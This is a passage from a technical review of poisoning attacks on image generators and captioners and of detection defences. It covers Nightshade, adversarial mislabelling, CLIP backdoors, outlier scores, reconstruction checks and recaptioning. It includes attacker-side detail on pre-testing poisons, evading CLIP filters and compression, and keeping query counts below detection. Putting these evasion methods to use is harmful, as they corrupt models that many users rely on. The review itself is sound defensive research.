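One of SafeCLIP's experiments seems to contradict this, but it set aside correctly captioned poisons only slightly more often than average pairs. Yang and colleagues added backdoor triggers to images with correct captions, and 94.5% of these images landed in the risky set. At that stage, the risky set held 88.6% of all the million pairs.

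A newer defence replaces suspicious captions. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, give each image the best-matching caption from a pool of 10,000. They argue that a single summary of an image can miss small inconsistencies, so they compare the parts of the image with the words of the caption. If S_uv is the similarity between image patch u and caption token v, the cost of matching them is C_uv = 1 − S_uv. The method then looks for the matching plan T that minimises

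Σ T_uv · C_uv + λH(T)

where T_uv is how much of patch u the plan assigns to token v, and λH(T) is a term that makes the calculation faster and more stable. Fixed totals for each patch and token prevent the plan from using only the easiest matches. The caption with the lowest total cost becomes the image's new caption.

On a million pairs, 0.5% of them poisoned, this method cut the success of the targeted attack from 93.75% to 0%, compared with 6.25% for SafeCLIP. But the best match for an altered dog photograph is probably another caption about a dog, so the generator would still learn cat-like features for the word "dog". The method could help if its comparison of parts detected the perturbation and it chose a caption about a cat, but Zhang and colleagues tested only attacks with false captions. They also warn that the extra computation may limit its use on large datasets.

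### What a stricter cutoff would do

Nightshade's poisons score somewhat lower than clean pairs on average, so raising the cutoff would catch more of them. The table estimates how many, using the bell-curve assumption from above. Only the first row's recall was measured. The filter also removes clean pictures of the target concept, so the last column converts the remaining poisons into the equivalent dose for a trainer who had kept every clean picture. This conversion makes the simplifying assumption that only the ratio of poisons to clean pictures matters.

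| Clean pairs discarded | Poisons caught | Poisons left out of 300 | Equivalent dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 159 | 177 |
| 20% | 64% | 107 | 134 |
| 30% | 75% | 74 | 106 |
| 50% | 89% | 34 | 68 |
| 67% | 95% | 15 | 45 |

A trainer who discarded two thirds of the clean data would still face the equivalent of 45 poisons, and in Shan and colleagues' experiments, 50 were enough for a 70–80% success rate. Discarding that much data can also make the model worse, as the MOSS team found with different filters.

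Even when the poisons' captions are false, a stricter threshold can exclude many more pairs. When Yang and colleagues raised SafeCLIP's required probability from 0.9 to 0.95, the safe set shrank from 11.4% to 5.8% of the million pairs, and from 10.3% to 0.7% of MSCOCO, a smaller dataset. SafeCLIP can start with a small safe set because it keeps learning from the risky images and captions separately and gradually lets more pairs back in. A filter that runs once before training permanently discards the pairs it rejects.

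The estimates also assume that the attacker posts every poison, but an attacker could test them first and post only those that pass. To get 100 that pass, the attacker would need to make about 190 poisons at the cutoff that Shan and colleagues tested, or nearly 900 at the cutoff that discards half of the clean data. At 94 seconds per poison, the larger batch would take about 23 hours on one graphics card. The attacker could also start from photographs that already score high, as *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) suggests for pictures with hidden logos.

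## Do poisoned images stand out in a feature space?

A CLIP score compares a picture with its own caption. A detector can also compare the picture with other pictures in the dataset and flag it if its features are unusual. This works very well against many backdoors in CLIP's training data. It looks less promising against clean-caption poisons, because their perturbation targets the generator's encoder and a successful poison has much the same features there as an ordinary picture of a cat.

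### How to score a neighbourhood

A typical outlier detector works as follows:

1. An encoder turns every image into features.
2. For each image q, the detector finds the k images with the closest features, which are its nearest neighbours.
3. It scores how sparse the space around q is.
4. It flags the images with the highest scores.

The simplest score is k-dist(q), the distance from q to its k-th nearest neighbour. The trouble with it is that some kinds of picture are thinly spread anyway, so a perfectly ordinary one can have distant neighbours. The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing the density around q with the density around its neighbours. A simplified version, SLOF, is

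SLOF(q) = (1/k) · Σ k-dist(q) / k-dist(o)

where the sum runs over the k neighbours o. If k-dist is 0.6 for q and 0.3 for each of its neighbours, the score is 2. A score near 1 means that q's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours' surroundings.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of images grows as one looks further away from q. If F(r) is the share of images within a distance r of q, then

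LID(q) = r · F′(r) / F(r), in the limit as r shrinks to 0.

The LID is about 2 if doubling a small distance brings in four times as many images, and about 3 if it brings in eight times as many. A score called DAO raises each ratio in SLOF to the power of the neighbour's LID. In the example above, the score of 2 would become 8 if the neighbours' LID were 3.

Earlier methods for image classifiers relied on labels. The spectral signatures method takes all images with one label, finds the direction in which their features vary most, and removes the images that lie furthest along it. Nearest-neighbour checks remove an image if most of its neighbours have a different label. Web captions are free text rather than labels from a fixed list, so neither method applies directly to a scraped dataset.

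### Backdoors in CLIP's training data

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, tested whether such scores can find backdoored images. They trained CLIP on a poisoned copy of CC3M, a web dataset from which they could still download 2.3 million image-caption pairs. They then searched for each image's nearest neighbours (k = 16) among the images and captions in a random batch of 2,048 pairs.

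The experiments covered ten attacks and two image encoder architectures, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Poisons made up 0.01% to 0.1% of the data. In most of the attacks, the poisoned images contain a trigger and their captions falsely mention a banana or another target. In the clean-label attack, the trigger appears only on images whose captions already mention a banana. The table shows SLOF's results on eight of the attacks. AUC is the chance that a random poison scores higher than a random clean image, so guessing gives 50%. "False positives" is the share of clean images that the detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the poisons.

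| Attack | AUC, ResNet-50 | False positives | AUC, ViT-B/16 | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 99.9% | 0.3% | 96.4% | 22.9% |
| Small patch, clean-label | 97.1% | 11.2% | 71.5% | 79.1% |
| Photo filter | 99.6% | 0.3% | 97.7% | 12.8% |
| Slight warping | 99.9% | 0.3% | 96.6% | 22.1% |
| Faint overlaid picture | 99.9% | 0.03% | 88.4% | 62.7% |
| Repeating pattern | 99.7% | 0.04% | 97.3% | 13.0% |
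| Three triggers, several targets | 98.7% | 4.4% | 86.2% | 56.1% |
| One photograph with many false captions | 99.96% | 0.06% | 98.5% | 5.7% |

With ResNet-50, the detector finds most of these attacks almost perfectly. The clean-label attack is the hardest to detect with both encoders and the most similar to a clean-caption poison. On two other web datasets, CC12M and RedCaps, SLOF's AUC for this attack was about 89% with ResNet-50. Even the 11.2% false positive rate on CC3M would mean flagging around 258,000 clean images to catch about 1,500 poisons.

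Discarding that many images may still be worthwhile. When Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained CLIP, the clean-label attack's success fell from 95% to 0%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 17.1% to 16.7%. Some high-scoring images were junk, such as placeholders reading "this image is no longer available". Others were near-copies of a birthday cake picture that appeared 798 times with the same caption. They concluded that the cake pictures had created an accidental backdoor, because a trigger recovered from them controlled 92% of the answers from their own CLIP model.

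Scoring all of CC3M took about 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, compared with 4.1 and 11.2 hours for two detectors originally designed for classifiers. This doesn't include training CLIP on the suspect data, which took roughly 100 GPU-hours for each attack.

### Why a shared trigger makes images stand out

A patch that always appears with the word "banana" is an easy clue, so CLIP learns to respond strongly to it. The poisoned images end up close together and far from everything else. They are too rare to keep each other from standing out by being near neighbours. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a given poison in a batch of 1,024 pairs has a 90% chance of being the only one, in which case its nearest neighbours are distant clean images.

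Rarity is only part of the explanation. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a batch of 2,048 contains about 100 poisons, and SLOF still had an AUC of 99.9% against the patch. Its AUC fell to 63% only when the rate reached 10%, and raising k from 16 to 256 restored it. LID failed at much lower rates. Its AUC dropped from 99% at a rate of 0.01% to below 1% at a rate of 1%, meaning the poisons' scores had gone from unusually high to unusually low.

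Nightshade shifts its poisoned images in a shared direction in the generator's feature space, without adding a common patch. In CLIP's feature space, poisoned photographs of dogs should mostly stay where the originals were, among other pictures of dogs. Martin and colleagues found that even inside LightShed, a network trained to detect such perturbations, images grouped mainly by content, with the Nightshade versions forming subgroups.

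Training CLIP on the suspect data, as Huang and colleagues did, might change this. If the altered dogs share a faint pattern, CLIP could learn to associate it with the word "dog", much as it learned to associate the patch with "banana" in the clean-label attack. But that attack was the hardest case even though the patch was an identical, high-contrast block of pixels. Huang and colleagues did not test Nightshade, so how well their method would work against it is unknown.

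Random batches also cause a problem for rare concepts. If 0.1% of captions mention a dog, a batch of 2,048 contains about two dog pictures, so most of a clean dog's 16 neighbours show something else. A picture captioned with a rarer word, such as "alien", is usually the only one in its batch. Clean pictures of a rare concept may therefore look isolated, and a filter that removes them leaves the concept easier to poison.

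### Outliers in the attacked encoder

Since the perturbation targets the generator's encoder, a natural response is to look for outliers in that encoder's features. The closest test is in *The Alignment Illusion*, which studies poisons in preference data, the pairs of images that people compare so that a generator can learn what they like. Each poison looks like a normal picture for its prompt, but a change of at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel moves its features towards another concept. As in Nightshade, the attacker minimises the distance between the poison's features and those of a target image in a chosen encoder.

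The study ran two general outlier detectors on the attacked encoder's features. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image lies from the average, adjusted for how much the data varies in each direction. Isolation Forest counts the random splits of the data needed to separate an image from the rest, and fewer splits indicate an outlier.

| Detector | AUC | Poisons caught at 1% false positives | Poisons caught at 5% false positives |
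|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.8% | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Isolation Forest | 41.7% | 0.3% | 2.6% |

Isolation Forest did worse than flagging images at random. Even the better AUC may be partly due to the poisons and the clean images coming from different image generators.

These results probably occur because the attack moves an image into a region of feature space that contains many normal images. If an altered picture of a dog has the features of a cat, it sits among many real cat pictures, so its position isn't unusual. The anomaly is that the picture shows a dog, which an outlier detector can't detect if it uses only that one set of features.

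Nightshade's poisons may be somewhat easier to find. Because the search stops before the features fully match a cat's, a poison could lie in a sparse region between dogs and cats, where a local score such as SLOF would detect it. Shan and colleagues ran an outlier detector on Nightshade, but they used training gradients rather than image features, so their result does not show whether the poisons stand out in a feature space.

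### Comparing neighbours in two spaces

A detector could also compare each picture's neighbours in CLIP's feature space with its neighbours in the generator's, and flag the picture if the two sets show different concepts. The altered dog picture has dogs for neighbours in CLIP's space, but should have more cats among its neighbours in the generator's.

One way to do this needs a reference collection of clean pictures whose subjects are known. Let c be the subject that is most common among the picture's k nearest neighbours in CLIP's features. The score is then

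disagreement = (share of CLIP neighbours that show c) − (share of generator neighbours that show c)

In an invented example where k is 20, a clean dog picture might have 18 dogs among its CLIP neighbours and 9 among its generator neighbours, for a score of 0.45. A poisoned one might have 17 and 3, for a score of 0.70. The threshold has to be set using clean pictures, because their neighbours will often differ between the two encoders too.

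This test is appealing because it is hard to evade without weakening the poison. An attacker could push the picture towards cats in CLIP's features as well, so that the two spaces agree, but then the picture no longer matches its caption about a dog, and an ordinary CLIP score may catch it. The attacker could also shift the generator's features less, but this weakens the poison. An attacker can still avoid detection by keeping the disagreement between the two spaces within the range that is normal for clean pictures.

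That range could be very wide, because the generator's encoder captures local appearance better than subject matter. The nearest neighbour of a brown dog on grass may be a brown cow on grass, because the colours and layout are similar. In the extreme case, the generator's neighbours would be unrelated to the subject, and a reference collection with equal numbers of pictures for 91 objects would supply about 0.2 dogs per 20 neighbours. Clean and poisoned dog images would then both score close to 1, so the test would be useless.

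A trained model could get around this problem. The generator manages to learn what a dog looks like from these same features, so the information must be in them, even if plain distances hide it. A defender could keep the generator's encoder F fixed and train a small network h on top of it, together with a text encoder, in the same way as CLIP. The score for an image x with caption features c would be

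cos(c, h(F(x)))

The network h can learn to ignore colour and layout and respond to whatever distinguishes dogs from cats in the generator's features. A poisoned image of a dog with a dog caption should then get a low score, because h receives cat-like features. The training data for h would have to be free of poisons for the concepts in question, or h could learn the false association too.

Shan and colleagues suggested a customised alignment model of this kind but tested neither it nor the comparison of neighbours. The argument for a matching model is stronger, because poisoning works only if a network can learn the wrong subject from these features. However, the generator learns from many poisons together, while a detector has to judge each picture separately, so a shift too small to recognise in one picture could still add up over a hundred.

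### Reconstruction checks

A trainer can use a latent diffusion model's decoder to check an image without neighbours or captions. The trainer passes the image x through the encoder E and the decoder D and measures how much D(E(x)) differs from x. A clean image should come back almost unchanged. If the encoder gives an altered picture of a dog the features of a cat, the decoder should produce something more like a cat.

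In *Disguised Copyright Infringement of Latent Diffusion Models*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried this on a different kind of altered image. They hid one picture inside another, so that a sketch of a house, for example, had nearly the same features as Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*. A model trained on three such sketches drew sunflowers. When they ran the disguised images through the autoencoder (the encoder and decoder together), the hidden content became visible.

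They also used the check as a detector. For each type of hidden content, they set the threshold at the lowest reconstruction error among the disguises, so that the detector caught all of them, then counted how many of 100 ordinary photographs it flagged.

| Hidden content | Number of disguises | Average error of disguises | Threshold | Clean images flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter "A" | 4 | 0.086 | 0.070 | 42 of 100 | 75.5% |
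| *Sunflowers* | 3 | 0.163 | 0.141 | 2 of 100 | 99.3% |
| Style of *The Starry Night* | 3 | 0.267 | 0.251 | 0 of 100 | 100% |

Ten disguises are far too few for a reliable detection rate, and the thresholds come from the same images used in the test. But the pattern makes sense, because a hidden letter changes only a small part of the picture, so its error is hardly larger than that of clean photographs, which averaged 0.066. A hidden style changes the whole picture and is easy to detect.

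Nightshade's pictures may be harder to detect than the paintings and styles. Lu and colleagues allowed up to 100,000 steps to match the hidden image's features, compared with Nightshade's 500, and for *Sunflowers* they had to start from a blurred copy of the painting. Nightshade starts from an unrelated photograph and stops at a fixed limit on visible change. Its decoded pictures might therefore look like slightly distorted dogs rather than cats, with errors similar to those of clean pictures with a lot of fine detail.

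### IMPRESS and attempts to pass the check

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *IMPRESS*, had earlier noticed the same inconsistency in pictures protected with Glaze. A Monet painting that Glaze had shifted towards Cubism looked visibly more Cubist after a diffusion model reconstructed it, while the original painting hardly changed. They used this for purification, which means removing the perturbation while keeping the picture. Starting from the protected picture x_p, IMPRESS searches for a picture x that minimises

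‖x − D(E(x))‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x, x_p) − Δ, 0)

The first term limits how much the image changes when reconstructed, and the second keeps it visually close to the protected image, with Δ as the permitted difference.

In their tests, a model trained on an artist's clean paintings imitated the style successfully 90.8% of the time, according to a CLIP-based classifier. Glaze reduced this to 42.5%, and purification raised it back to 87.0%. So the reconstruction error contains enough information to undo much of Glaze's effect. These figures are not detection rates, though, and the experiments covered Glaze and PhotoGuard, a tool for protecting images against editing, but not Nightshade.

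An attacker who knows about the check can include the reconstruction error when searching for a perturbation. Cao and colleagues did this with Glaze, using a weight β for the new term. With β at 40, the protection was as strong as before and imitation succeeded 40.8% of the time, but purification still raised that rate to 81.9%. With β at 1,000, most of the protection was gone, and imitation succeeded 77.1% of the time even without purification. The researchers argue that the two goals conflict, because protection has to change how the model interprets the picture, while the new term limits that change.

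Lu and colleagues found the same conflict. When they added a similar term to the search for disguises that hide a letter, the decoded pictures no longer revealed the letter, but a model trained on the disguises didn't learn it either.

These results are encouraging for the defender, but an attacker might still evade detection. Glaze lost none of its strength at β = 40, and a detector's success there would depend on how far the reconstruction error had fallen. Purification can work on a picture whose error is too small for a threshold to flag. A Nightshade attacker could also lower the error by making each picture slightly weaker, then post more pictures to compensate.

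### If the poisoner used a different encoder

Lu and colleagues checked their disguises with the same encoder they had used to make them, which is the easiest case. A poisoner and a trainer may well use different encoders. If a poisoner crafts a picture against one model's encoder and a curator reconstructs it with another's, the features may shift less and the decoded picture may look normal. Comparing neighbours between two spaces and using a matching model both have the same weakness.

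Some of the poisons a trainer misses this way are harmless. If a perturbation barely changes the features in the trainer's own encoder, the generator mostly learns from a normal picture of a dog. But a shift could be too small to detect and still large enough to affect training. This is a realistic worry because Nightshade's poisons usually work on models other than the one they were made with, though Shan and colleagues did not measure how much the features moved in those other models.

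Curators can run the check with several public encoders, which should also catch poisons made for a model other than their own, but each encoder adds false positives. If five encoders each independently flag 1% of clean pictures, the curator loses 4.9% of them. A company with a private encoder has an advantage because an attacker can't test pictures against it before posting them. The publisher of an open dataset is in a weaker position because it doesn't know which encoder its users will train with.

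A generator that works directly on pixels may have no autoencoder to run the check with. DeepFloyd is one such model, and it is still vulnerable to Nightshade. Its trainer would have to use another model's autoencoder and hope the attacker had used a similar one.

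## Does recaptioning remove or expose the poison?

Recaptioning can't fix a poisoned sample whose caption was already true. It also gives attackers a new target, because a perturbed image can make the captioner write a false description.

### Three poisons and one captioner

Suppose three people each want a generator to draw cats when prompted for dogs. The first posts ordinary cat photographs with captions about dogs. The second posts Nightshade pictures, which show dogs and have true captions. The third posts cat photographs perturbed to make the captioner describe a dog. A trainer collects all the pictures and replaces every caption.

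| Picture | Web caption | New caption | What the generator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | "a dog" | "a cat" | "Cat" goes with a cat's features |
| Dog, altered against the generator's encoder | "a dog" | "a dog" | "Dog" goes with cat-like features |
| Cat, altered against the captioner | Anything | "a dog" | "Dog" goes with a cat's features |

The ordinary cat photograph becomes a useful training example, except in pipelines that still use some web captions.

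Wu and colleagues call the attack on the captioner adversarial mislabelling. The attacker can post a picture of a cat with an accurate web caption. The false pair first appears in the trainer's pipeline, when the captioner mislabels the picture.

### Nightshade's test with BLIP

Shan and colleagues tested recaptioning with 300 poisons per concept. They replaced every caption in the training data with a new one generated by BLIP, a captioner from 2022. They then used the new pairs to train one model from scratch and to update Stable Diffusion XL. BLIP's captions for the poisoned pictures often contained the target concept or a related one, and attack success fell by less than 6 percentage points on both models.

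A new caption still helps the attacker if it contains a word related to the targeted concept. For example, if the target is "dog" and BLIP captions a poisoned image as "a puppy on the grass", the generator learns cat-like features for "puppy", which also damages its images for "dog".

The attack needs fewer than 300 poisons, so recaptioning could have disabled many of them and still caused only a small drop. Results for smaller doses on Stable Diffusion XL suggest that a fall from 97% to 91% corresponds to losing about half of the poisons. Recaptioning might therefore help more against an attacker with only 100 poisons, but Shan and colleagues don't report how many of the new captions failed to mention a dog.

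The Nightshade paper attributes this result to most captioners being built on alignment models such as CLIP, because Nightshade's perturbation changes the features those models extract only slightly. It argues that the defence would need a captioner that extracts the correct text from a poisoned picture. To protect the generator, that text would have to match the features the generator trains on, so the caption would need to be "a cat" even though a person would see a dog.

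### Would a newer captioner help?

Developers now use much stronger captioners than BLIP, but these should be even more likely to recognise the dog. In 2025, Wu and colleagues still expected clean-caption poisons to survive recaptioning, but they cited the BLIP test and did not repeat it with a newer model.

Longer captions might weaken the poison somewhat. BLIP usually writes a short phrase, while many recent pipelines use detailed descriptions. If a poisoned image's caption also mentions the beach, the collar and the evening light, the word "dog" makes up less of the text that the generator associates with the cat-like features. However, clean dog pictures get longer captions too, so the poisons would not necessarily have less influence relative to them.

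The outcome could change if the captioner and the generator used the same image encoder, such as SigLIP-2. If a perturbation made a picture of a dog resemble a cat in that encoder's features, the captioner might write "a cat". The new caption would then match the features, and the picture would be harmless.

An attacker could try to prevent this by changing the features that matter to the generator while keeping the caption true. *FAIRP* (2026) describes a comparable attack on systems that search a collection of images to answer questions. The altered images mislead the search, but the captioner still describes their original content, because search and captioning are sensitive to different, partly overlapping regions of an image. Such an attack might be harder if the generator and captioner shared an encoder.

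### How well adversarial mislabelling works

Wu and colleagues attacked three open captioners with pictures from two datasets, LAION-Aesthetic and Photo-Concept-Bucket. They chose 25 pairs of concepts, such as "cat" and "statue", and allowed each pixel to change by at most 16 of the 255 brightness levels. They counted a picture as mislabelled if its new caption named the target concept, didn't name what the picture showed, and had a higher CLIP score with a picture of the target than with the original.

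| Captioner | Mislabelled, LAION-Aesthetic | Mislabelled, Photo-Concept-Bucket |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 73% | 89% |
| BLIP-3 | 71% | 93% |
| CogVLM | 72% | 91% |

The researchers think the attack worked better on Photo-Concept-Bucket because its photographs contain more detail in which to hide a perturbation. Many LAION-Aesthetic pictures, by contrast, show one object on a plain background. Asking CogVLM for captions in five different ways made little difference. The false captions were about as long as the true ones.

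They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 12,500 pairs that included mislabelled pictures for 25 concepts, and measured attack success as in the Nightshade tests.

| Mislabelled pictures per concept | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 25 | 58% |
| 50 | 82% |
| 75 | 87% |
| 100 | 89% |
| 125 | 95% |

These doses count only pictures that already had a false caption. With a mislabelling rate of 72%, an attacker would have to post about 174 pictures to get 125 poisons. The test also favoured the attacker because, at the highest dose, the 25 attacks together made up a quarter of the training data, far more than one would expect in a large scrape. In a test closer to real training, the group trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch on about 500,000 pairs. With 500 poisons for each of 25 concepts, or 2.5% of the data, the attack succeeded 97% of the time.

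The attack works on generators with very different designs because it gives them false captions instead of exploiting their encoders. With 125 poisons per concept, its success rate was 94% on Stable Diffusion XL and 99% on FLUX. The perturbed pictures did slightly better than unaltered pictures with the same kind of false caption on Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not on FLUX. Wu and colleagues suggest that the perturbation helped on Stable Diffusion 2.1 by increasing the training loss and so making the model change more at each step.

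They also argue that Nightshade's pictures probably have little effect on generators other than the one they were made for. Nightshade's own tests on different models contradict this.

### Captioners the attacker can't inspect

Pictures made to fool one open captioner misled other captioners less than 1% of the time. Wu and colleagues therefore developed a version of the attack that transfers better between captioners and tested it on two commercial services. Microsoft's captioner mislabelled 42% of the pictures and Google's 45%. The group then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on pictures that had fooled the services, paired with the services' captions. The attack succeeded 82% of the time with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's.

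An attacker can send pictures to such a service first and post only the ones it mislabels. The researchers needed about five queries per picture, which makes the attack hard to spot from the queries because existing detection methods are designed to catch attackers who send thousands. Microsoft told the researchers that it assessed the work as having no security impact.

Both companies may have changed their captioners since 2025, but captioners in general remain vulnerable to altered images. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) altered about 1.2% of each image's area and made captioning models produce a chosen caption 94% to 96% of the time.

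### Filters for false captions

Adversarial mislabelling makes the new caption false, a weakness that Nightshade lacks. Wu and colleagues tested four filters, each set to discard 5% of clean pairs. They used CogVLM and the four concept pairs that were easiest to mislabel.

| What the filter measures | Poisons caught |
|---|---|
| Image quality | 6% |
| Caption quality | 1% |
| Training loss | 45% |
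| Match between image and caption | 100% |

The image-quality filter leaves about 117 of 125 poisons, which is barely better than discarding pairs at random, which would catch 5%. The caption-quality filter catches even fewer because the captioner writes false descriptions as fluently as true ones. The loss filter leaves about 69 poisons, still enough for a success rate above 80% according to the dose experiment.

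The filter that checks whether the picture and caption match uses CLIP scores. It caught every poison in the basic attack because the picture shows a cat and the caption describes a dog. But when the group designed the pictures to pass this filter as well, it caught only 6% of the poisons. The table compares these results with Shan and colleagues' tests of the same kind of filter.

| Poison | Is the caption true? | Clean pairs discarded | Poisons caught |
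|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched-caption poison | No | 10% | 89% |
| Nightshade | Yes | 10% | 47% |
| Adversarial mislabelling, basic | No | 5% | 100% |
| Adversarial mislabelling, adaptive | No | 5% | 6% |
| Adversarial mislabelling, for unfamiliar captioners | No | 5% | 13% |

The filter largely misses Nightshade because the captions are true, even though Nightshade's creators did nothing to evade it. With adversarial mislabelling, the attacker has to get a false caption past CLIP. This proved feasible, perhaps because captioners and CLIP use similar image encoders, so an image change that causes errors in one can also cause them in the other. Wu and colleagues did not design the version for unfamiliar captioners to pass the filter, but they prepared it with public encoders that included CLIP's. A trainer with a private alignment model might therefore catch more than 13%.

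Recaptioning could also make a CLIP filter more sensitive to Nightshade. Many clean pictures on the web have captions that barely describe them, so the scores of clean pairs vary widely and a poison with a slightly low score doesn't stand out. If a captioner describes every picture accurately, the clean scores should vary less. Shan and colleagues tested filtering and recaptioning separately, so their results don't show whether the combination would catch more than 47%.

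### Changing the picture before captioning

A trainer can caption a compressed, blurred or noisy copy of each picture and still train the generator on the original. The change is meant to disrupt the perturbation but leave the subject recognisable. Wu and colleagues tested this against the basic attack and an adaptive one designed to survive JPEG compression.

| Change to the copy | Mislabelled, basic | Mislabelled, adaptive | Attack success, basic | Attack success, adaptive |
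|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% | 4% | 94% |
| Blur | 11% | 42% | 9% | 76% |
| Added noise | 26% | 63% | 58% | 86% |

JPEG compression stopped the basic attack completely but had almost no effect on the adaptive one. The adaptive images also survived blur and noise fairly well, although the researchers had prepared them only for compression. Purification with a diffusion model worked better but required much more computation.

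None of this would help against Nightshade. The captioner would describe a dog whether it received the altered original or the copy, and the generator would still train on the original.

### Using several captioners

Nvidia's pipeline for the SANA generator uses several captioners for each picture and selects one caption, with some preference for high CLIP scores. Wu and colleagues tested the adaptive attack on an imitation of this pipeline with three captioners. When the pipeline always chose the caption with the highest CLIP score, it chose a false one for 99% of the poisons, and the attack succeeded 84% of the time. The selection rule helped the attacker because the attack was designed to raise the false caption's score.

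With the most random selection, the pipeline mislabelled 38% of the poisons, close to the one-third expected if the attack misled only one of the three captioners. The attack success rate was still 60%.

A trainer who uses several captioners could also look for disagreement between them. If one describes a dog and the other two describe a cat, the picture is suspect. The version of the attack that transfers better misled LLaVA with 73% of pictures, BLIP-3 with 81% and CogVLM with only 19%, so at most 19% can have misled all three. Comparing the captions might expose many of the others. Wu and colleagues did not test this, and clean pictures with several subjects would also cause disagreement. All three captioners would probably describe a Nightshade picture of a dog as a dog, so the comparison would miss it.

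### Comparing the old caption with the new one

Dataset builders can also keep the web caption and check whether it agrees with the captioner's description. Mahmoud, Elhoushi and colleagues (2023), in *Sieve*, developed a score for this. BLIP writes several captions for a picture, and the method strips phrases such as "a photo of" from both these captions and the web caption. A language model then turns each text into features. If T is the web caption, G₁ to G_r are the new captions and S gives the features of a text, the score is

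max over j of cos(S(G_j), S(T))

The method takes the best match because one picture can have many accurate descriptions. In one example, the web caption was "The Best Places to Stay in Kaikoura, New Zealand", and BLIP generated a caption about a living room with a large window and a couch. The image and web caption had a CLIP score of 0.30, enough to pass LAION's cutoff, but comparing the two captions gave a score of only 0.12. In another example, the caption "A view of the interior pool" had a CLIP score of 0.23 with its image, but it matched BLIP's description of a large indoor swimming pool well.

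Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to improve CLIP's training data, not to protect it from attackers. They combined the new score with the CLIP score and kept the highest-scoring 20% of pairs. Models trained on these pairs averaged 2.6 percentage points higher across 38 tasks than models trained on pairs selected by CLIP score alone when the pool held 128 million pairs, and 1.7 points higher when it held 1.28 billion.

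Comparing the web caption with the new one should catch an ordinary cat photograph captioned as a dog. It should also catch an adversarially mislabelled cat if the web caption truthfully mentions a cat. But the attacker can write "a dog" in the web caption too, so that the two captions agree. The picture would still have to pass a CLIP filter, which the adaptive version of the attack can usually do. A Nightshade picture passes the comparison without these extra steps, because both captions truthfully mention a dog.

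The hotel example also shows why precision would be low. Web captions often contain advertising, names or news that a captioner cannot infer from the picture, so most low scores come from unhelpful captions and only rarely from attacks.

A comparison that involves the generator's encoder is more likely to detect Nightshade. The trainer could caption both the original picture and its reconstruction by the generator's autoencoder. If the caption changes from "a dog" to "a cat", the encoder is probably responding to something people can't see. However, a Nightshade picture may still look like a dog after reconstruction, and then both captions would mention a dog.

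### Asking a model about the picture

A model can also answer specific questions about a picture instead of describing it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *VDC*, used this to check labels:

1. ChatGPT writes questions that fit the label. For "airplane", it might ask whether the object is designed for flying.
2. InstructBLIP, a model that accepts both images and text, answers these questions and two general ones about the picture.
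3. The method calculates the share of answers that agree with the label and removes the picture if the share is below one half.

In tests with six backdoor attacks that changed the labels, the method caught 99.9% of poisons on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten categories, and wrongly removed 2.75% of clean pictures. Even on a dataset of ten dog breeds, where a wrong label is harder to notice, it caught 98.7% of poisons and removed 4.1% of clean pictures. But Zhu and colleagues state that the method is unsuitable for attacks that leave the label correct. If an altered picture of a dog is still labeled "dog", the model's answers to questions about the picture should support the label.

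Chang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *What's Pulling the Strings?*, report a much better result on Nightshade. Their detector, ConceptLens, uses the internal values of ALBEF, a model trained on images and text, rather than its final answers. It measures three things:

- the similarity between the features of the picture and those of the text;
- how confidently the model predicts a hidden word, such as "dog", from the picture and the rest of the text;
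- which parts of the picture the model associates with that word.

The detector learns the normal range of these values from clean pictures and uses Mahalanobis distance to flag any picture too far outside it. The test used 500 dog pictures, all captioned "a photo of a dog".

| Detector | Nightshade poisons caught | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptLens | 100% | 0.4% |
| CLIP score | 89.4% | 19% |
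| Difference between the picture and one generated from its caption | 100% | 16% |
| Training loss | 16% | 11% |

This is the strongest evidence that a vision-language model can expose Nightshade even when the model would caption the image correctly. The perturbation may leave "dog" as the most likely description but lower the model's confidence or change which parts of the picture it associates with the word, and the caption alone doesn't show these changes.

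The conditions were unusually easy, though. Every picture showed the same kind of animal and had the same caption, so the normal range was narrow. In a web dataset, the detector would need a normal range for each of thousands of concepts, and captions would vary widely. ALBEF's training data also included SBU Captions, the source of the clean pictures, so these may have looked more regular than new pictures would. If the false-positive rate refers to the 500 clean pictures, 0.4% is only two of them, too few to predict the rate in a large scrape.

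The CLIP result also suggests that these poisons were easier to detect than those in the original Nightshade study. That study's bell-curve estimate implies that a filter flagging 19% of clean pictures would catch about 63% of poisons, compared with 89.4% here. Testing ConceptLens on varied web captions and on poisons designed to evade it would be more informative.

### Logos that reviewers accept

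ConceptLens could not detect poisons that made a generator draw Pepsi when asked for cola. Such pictures match their captions, since a can of Pepsi is a can of cola. *Silent Branding Attack* studied a similar problem by using an image editor to blend logos into objects where they looked natural, such as a backpack or a mug, and leaving the captions unchanged. Unlike Nightshade's changes, the logos are visible to anyone who looks closely.

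The edits changed the average CLIP score between picture and caption by only 0.008. The researchers also asked people to imagine that they were selecting training data, showed them 25 edited and 25 original pictures, and warned them that some had been manipulated. The reviewers rarely rejected the edited pictures as manipulated, but easily noticed logos pasted at random. GPT-4o, given the same instructions, rejected slightly more of the edited pictures than people did, but it rejected the originals almost as often, so it barely distinguished them. The researchers had left out pictures in which the logo repeatedly looked unrealistic, as a careful attacker would.

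Without a link to a particular word, the attack needs a very large share of the data. When a quarter of the training pictures contained the logo, it appeared in 10.5% of generated pictures. The version closest to a concept-targeted poison adds the logo only to pictures of backpacks. When these poisons made up 5% of the data, the logo appeared in 48.5% of generated pictures.

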